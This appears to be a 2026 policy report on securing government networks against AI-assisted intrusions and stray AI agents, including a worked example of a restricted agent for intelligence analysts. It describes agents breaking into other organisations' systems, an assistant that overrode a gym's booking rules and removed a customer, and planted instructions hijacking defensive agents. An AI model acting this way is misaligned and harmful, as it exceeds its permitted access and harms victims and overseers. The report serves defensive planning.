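An agent in training at a Chinese company might get into the control systems of an American electricity company. American investigators would trace it to China and find a Chinese model and administrator's access, much as they would after a campaign by Storm-0940. If the Chinese government denied any involvement, the denial could be honest, because the developer may not have noticed yet. OpenAI needed about a week to recognise its own agents, even after the victim's public announcement, and Australia did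 not hear until September about what had happened in June. The American government might have to decide how to respond well before that. A government that did order an attack could also blame a stray agent, and its denial would sound the same as an honest one.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. Such a channel could help here if one government can quickly tell the other that an agent is loose and that nobody sent it. But that government may not know, because the agent's developer hasn't noticed or hasn't told it. It may also prefer to say nothing, because admitting to the break-in invites blame and a demand for payment. Even if it does speak up, the other government may not believe it.

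OpenAI and Hugging Face established what had happened by comparing credentials, which suggests a partial way for a government to convince a victim that a break-in was an accident. The government could send the victim a list of the credentials the agent took and the accounts it created, and have the developer shut the agent down at a stated time while the victim watched. A spy agency could send the same list to disguise a deliberate break-in, but it would lose its access by doing so. That discourages false claims of accident but doesn't rule them out, because an agency that had already copied what it wanted might accept the loss.

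To learn of a stray agent in time, a government would have to rely on its own country's developers to recognise it and report it within hours, while a message through the channel could still affect a decision. The agencies' October guidance on notifying victims is only voluntary. If reporting had taken as long as it did in the Medicare case, a message through the channel would have arrived about three months late.

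## Defensive priorities for national-security agencies

Suppose a security agency can pay for one more team. An official who puts hostile people first would probably have it shut down forgotten websites and install overdue fixes, since ARTEX users look for those openings. An official who worries more about AI itself would have the team test agents before the agency uses them and build reliable ways to stop them. An official who sees both threats as one security problem would start with access rights and network separation, which limit the damage from either cause.

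All three officials would accept least privilege, separated networks, logs that an intruder can't alter, and a rehearsed response. They would also protect model weights, though for different reasons. They disagree mainly about how to spend the money left over, and many agencies have not reached that stage. Rocky Campione, a former chief information officer at the Department of Energy, said in December 2026 that agencies make intruders' work much easier by neglecting the fundamentals, according to MeriTalk.

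### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

The Five Eyes are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence. Their cybersecurity agencies released joint advice on AI agents on 1 May 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the dangers into five kinds:

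- Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than it needs, or when somebody steals its identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from poor choices at set-up, such as checking an agent's permissions once at the start instead of before each action.
- Behaviour risks cover agents that do something harmful or unexpected. An agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.
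- Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, so that one agent's mistake spreads to the others.
- Accountability risks arise when several agents share a task and nobody can work out which of them caused a wrong payment.

The agencies list prompt injection and an agent's own misdirected shortcuts in the same category, behaviour. This grouping fits the view that intrusion and machine takeover are one problem. The October practices for developers, however, exclude hijacked agents from "control incidents".

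Their example of a privilege risk is an agent that handles procurement. For convenience, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when it is first deployed. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's access. The attacker alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, because the logs show a trusted agent apparently doing its job.

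This organisation needed to give the agent less access, or to have a person approve changes to contracts. Better logs alone would not have protected it.

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and should extend an agent's access and independence in stages. They want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security methods mature. Nobody can list every mistake an agent might make, but an organisation can often arrange to undo mistakes it didn't foresee.

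The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a small case from August in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put the customer back.

Reversibility helps less with secrets. An agency can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't recall a file that an AI agent has sent to a foreign intelligence service. An agency that holds secrets therefore also has to restrict what its AI agents can send.

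The US government has pushed for faster adoption. In the same month as the guidance, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June, Trump told the national security agencies to adopt AI faster while ensuring that the systems they use are "robust, steerable, controllable", as New Kerala (2026) reported. Agencies can follow both the guidance and American policy if the models on classified networks mostly answer questions. Doing both is much harder if the models act as agents, because almost everything on a classified network is sensitive.

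### Nine priorities in order

The Five Eyes agencies recommend more than 100 practices but don't rank them. An agency with limited staff needs to prioritize. The ranking below starts with the measures that stop the most common intrusions soonest, and places each measure after the ones it depends on.

1. Expose fewer systems to the internet and install fixes faster. Most AI-assisted intrusions so far have relied on known weaknesses, and no agent can break into a website that the agency has switched off. Nobody can install every fix at once, so CISA has a directive on ranking them by risk.
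2. Check identities strongly. Staff should have physical keys that work only with the genuine login page, and the agency should remove older login methods that don't ask for one. Each agent needs its own identity too, with credentials that expire when its task ends.
3. Apply least privilege to people and agents. This follows identity checks because a rule about who may open a file means little if the system can't tell who is asking.
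4. Separate the networks. Some permissions will be wrong, and separation limits what an intruder can reach when they are. It costs more than the earlier measures because it changes how staff work.
5. Protect the logs. CISA advises agencies to collect them on a separate platform that resists tampering. Research by the software company Elastic found that two-thirds of security centres lose a full day each week pulling data together from disconnected tools, MeriTalk reports.
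6. Rehearse the response. This is cheap, but a team can't respond well without logs to read or a way to cut off one part of the network.
7. Protect training data and model weights. For an agency that only uses other people's models, this mostly means protecting the documents it adapts them with. For a developer of leading models it belongs near the top.
8. Pay independent attackers to test all of this. If they come too early, they will spend their time reporting flaws that the agency already knows about.
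9. Replace weak encryption. This threat is the least immediate, but the work is slow, so an agency should start now with the secrets it has to keep longest.

Patching and new encryption mainly counter intruders, including those who use AI. Securing training data and weights mainly protects AI systems. Identity checks, least privilege, separation, logs, rehearsals and outside testing serve both purposes.

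### Putting an agent on an unclassified network

Suppose an intelligence agency wants an AI agent to help 100 analysts who follow foreign news and shipping records. None of the material is classified, but the analysts' questions are sensitive, as they were in the CIA's open-source system. The figures in this example are invented.

The agency first has to decide what the AI agent can reach. The agent has to read untrusted foreign websites and handle sensitive questions. If it could also send messages out, it would have what the law firm Mallesons calls the "lethal trifecta", so the agency should block it from sending them.

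A separate program can download the same list of websites every hour, whatever the analysts have asked, and the agent can read the stored copies. The websites' owners then can't tell from the visits what any analyst is asking. During a task, the agent can open only the files of the analyst who asked for help, and it can write only to a drafts folder. It has no access to email and can't change its own permissions. These limits make the agent less useful, since it can't follow a link to a page that the program hasn't downloaded.

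If the agent does 300 tasks a day with 20 actions each, approving every action at ten seconds each would take almost 17 hours of staff time a day, and hardly anyone would read what they approved. Reading and drafting should need no approval. An analyst should approve any draft before it enters the shared database, and a security officer should approve any new website. If that comes to 30 decisions a day, staff can spend two minutes on each and use only an hour in total. The agent should not be able to delete anything, so nobody needs to approve deletions.

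The agency should make these choices itself. The Five Eyes agencies warn against letting an agent decide when it needs permission.

The program that carries out the agent's commands should record each question, page, command and result on a system that the agent can't reach. Only a few people should be able to read this log, because it holds every analyst's questions in one place and is therefore a good target for a spy.

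The duty officer needs a quick way to stop the agent. Cancelling its credentials ends all its access at once, and the officer can then stop the program and disconnect its part of the network. The agent should also stop automatically in some cases, such as when it tries to contact an outside address. Only a person should be able to restart it. The analysts should keep their old search tool, because an officer will hesitate to switch off an agent that everybody needs for the day's work.

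### A three-hour intrusion and a four-hour response

An intruder now signs in to this network with an analyst's stolen password. He needs three hours to get administrator rights, about as long as the fastest ARTEX case the FBI has described. The security team needs four hours to cut him off. The alert takes 30 minutes to appear, an hour passes before anyone reads it, the investigation takes another hour, and getting permission to disconnect the system takes 90 minutes.

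| Change | Intruder becomes administrator after | Team cuts him off after | Who is first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 h | 4 h | Intruder, by 1 h |
| The alert appears after 5 minutes | 3 h | 3 h 35 min | Intruder, by 35 min |
| Somebody reads the alert within 5 minutes | 3 h | 3 h 5 min | Intruder, by 5 min |
| The duty officer can disconnect the system within 5 minutes | 3 h | 2 h 35 min | Team, by 25 min |
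| Separated networks delay the intruder by 2 hours | 5 h | 4 h | Team, by 1 h |
| Separated networks, and the duty officer can disconnect the system | 5 h | 2 h 35 min | Team, by 2 h 25 min |

Giving the duty officer advance authority to contain an attack is the cheapest single change that reverses the result. It takes a written order and some practice. CISA likewise urges organisations to name the people who may contain an attack. The agency would have to buy a faster alarm, and that wouldn't help enough because most of the delay comes after the alarm.

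A 25-minute margin is thin, and by then the intruder has had more than two and a half hours to read the analyst's files. Separating the networks gives the team more room for error. A strong identity check would have stopped this intruder at the login page, but he might have come in through a supplier instead, as happened to ConnectWise's customers.

The result also depends on how the agency set up its agent. If it had given the agent an administrator's rights for convenience, the intruder could ask the agent, in the analyst's name, to create an administrator account for him. If that takes him one hour in total, he beats the response by 95 minutes even when the duty officer has full authority, and on these figures no single improvement to the response would catch him. Giving the agent only the rights it needs matters more here than anything the security team does afterwards.

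An automatic rule could suspend the analyst's account as soon as the alert appears, after 30 minutes. That is well before an intruder who takes three hours would finish. But Elastic found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection, so the suspension would probably still come too late to prevent the first misuse.

### Who is in charge

Which agency sets the rules for the analysts' network depends more on its function than on whether it holds classified information. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gives the legal definition of a national security system, which includes any federal information system that involves intelligence activities. The network may well qualify even though nothing on it is classified. It would then come under the rules for national security systems, where NSA has the leading technical role, rather than CISA's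 directives for civilian agencies.

The FBI leads the investigation of significant incidents. In its September 2026 cyber strategy, it says it wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and warning its partners from days to hours, and then to minutes. A warning that takes a day would not help against the intruder in the example, but it may help his next victim.

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to coordinate all this. Besides Clayton, its leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Townhall (2026), Trump gave the force 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what part the government should play in overseeing it. The force is also reviewing how agencies find out about AI-related breaches.

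The 120-day deadline is either 1 February 2027, counting from Trump's announcement on 4 October, or 12 February, counting from the Force's first meeting on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. Stan (2026) uses the later date in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. At that meeting the Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last topic puts loss of control on the official agenda, even though Clayton mostly talks about adversaries.

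### What is binding

| Document | Whom it binds |
|---|---|
| CISA's directive on ranking fixes | Federal civilian agencies |
| Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security | National security agencies |
| The Five Eyes guidance on agents | Nobody |
| The October practices for AI developers | Nobody |
| The White House accord with AI companies | Nobody, legally |

On 9 October the Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A week later, NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling such incidents (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Stan reports that the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. On 17 October Clayton said that mandatory reporting was under consideration (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026). Michael is designing the system through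 which developers would report.

By 12 November, officials from the White House task force had asked agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer, to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force wants regulators to spare companies whose defences AI overwhelmed.

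The offer addresses a real problem. Developers have often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. But a company that ignored a fix for a year could also say that AI had overwhelmed it. The government could avoid rewarding neglect by giving relief only to companies that had basic protections in place and report within a few days.

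Another obstacle is that a 2015 law protecting companies when they share threat information was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, companies may be reluctant to use even a well-designed reporting system.

The accord's signatories promised to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and they want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

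### Legislation, staff and money

Congress may replace some of these promises with law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and several incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Michael warned in November that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" might write a law that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He promised to publish, within a week or two, a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers.

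The annual defence bill is the most likely route for quick legislation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties want the bill to include stricter controls on AI chip exports, after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Chip controls might hamper a thief with a stolen model, but they would not protect an agency that has left its websites unpatched or given an AI agent too much access.

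Staff shortages may matter as much as missing laws. Moira Bergin, who works for the Democrats on the House subcommittee that oversees CISA, told the same December panel as Campione that the country was seeing "the consequences of deferred investment in security". She said incoming House Democrats would try to reverse cuts to federal agencies and speed up cybersecurity hiring, but the remarks MeriTalk reported included no figure for CISA. Even with more money, CISA would need time to recruit and train people, so new hires would do little for the agencies under attack this winter.

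Bergin also explained that security struggles to get funding because politicians like to show voters what they have spent money on, and voters can't see a secure network.

The government's work on the models themselves receives even less support. The Commerce Department's AI centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. An official who takes loss of control seriously could reasonably fund this centre first, since a few million dollars would make a large difference to it and hardly any to the Pentagon.

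The administration has also tried to do more without new money. In July it launched Gold Eagle, through which government and industry jointly identify software weaknesses and decide which to deal with first. Verdict reports that the program uses existing authority and resources. That made it quick to start, but finding flaws faster helps only if someone has time to fix them.

### Whether agencies should secure private laboratories

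The case for government help is that the likely thieves include foreign states. RAND doubted that developers could on their own keep out the most capable states, and security agencies know things about foreign intelligence services that they can't publish.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Axios in October that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility," as quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. He was answering warnings about existential risk, but the principle would also cover theft. The administration accepts some role too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the country must protect its intellectual property from adversaries' cyberattacks, and that the government should partner with innovators and not stifle them. The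 FBI also promises to investigate and disrupt theft from technology companies.

There are good objections to having agencies guard the laboratories directly. Taxpayers would be paying to protect some of the world's richest companies. An intelligence agency might go easy on a developer whose models it wanted to use. It would also have to choose which developers to protect, although the White House says it doesn't pick winners. Specialists working at private laboratories would be unavailable to repair the government's own systems.

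Dividing the work between developers and the government would meet most of these objections. Developers would pay for their own security, and the government would set a minimum standard, warn developers about particular spies and send skilled testers to check whether a thief could get in. A small team that tests five developers in turn probably does more good than one that guards a single building. People who fear loss of control would want the same testers to check whether an AI agent could get out.

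### Where these measures fall short

An agency can follow every rule and still be easy to break into. The organisation in the Five Eyes example had reviewed its procurement agent's permissions when the agent entered service, so counting completed reviews would miss the problem, as would counting installed fixes. Agencies learn more from measuring how long independent attackers take to reach something valuable and how long staff take to stop them, because those two times decided the outcome in the example.

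Human reviewers also become less careful over time, and the agency can measure this by adding deliberately bad drafts to the queue. If analysts catch only seven in ten, the agency shouldn't rely on their approval for anything it can't undo.

Automated defences can respond to intrusions faster than people can. John Harmon of Elastic told MeriTalk that defenders can't answer "machine-speed intrusions with only human-speed processes". Elastic sells security software, but the three-hour example supports his claim. However, an attacker can turn automated defences against their owner. If the system suspends an account after a few wrong passwords, an attacker can enter wrong passwords for all 100 analysts and stop the agency's work without getting in.

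Defensive AI agents add a further risk because, to investigate an intrusion, they have to read files and logs that the intruder may have written. These can contain planted instructions, and an agent that follows them may have the power to disconnect systems. GAO warns that generative AI can expand the attack surface. Its policy options include keeping a rule-based tool or manual procedure ready in case the AI fails, and restricting the use of unpredictable AI in important functions until it is certified.

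An agency can get much of the speed of automated defense with less risk by automating only small, reversible steps. For example, a fixed rule could suspend an account for an hour, with a limit on how many accounts it can suspend at once, while the duty officer decides whether to disconnect the network. A mistaken suspension would stop one analyst's work for an hour, whereas a defensive agent that wrongly disconnected the network would stop the work of all 100 analysts. The agency might then spend the day finding out whether an intruder had instructed the agent to do it.
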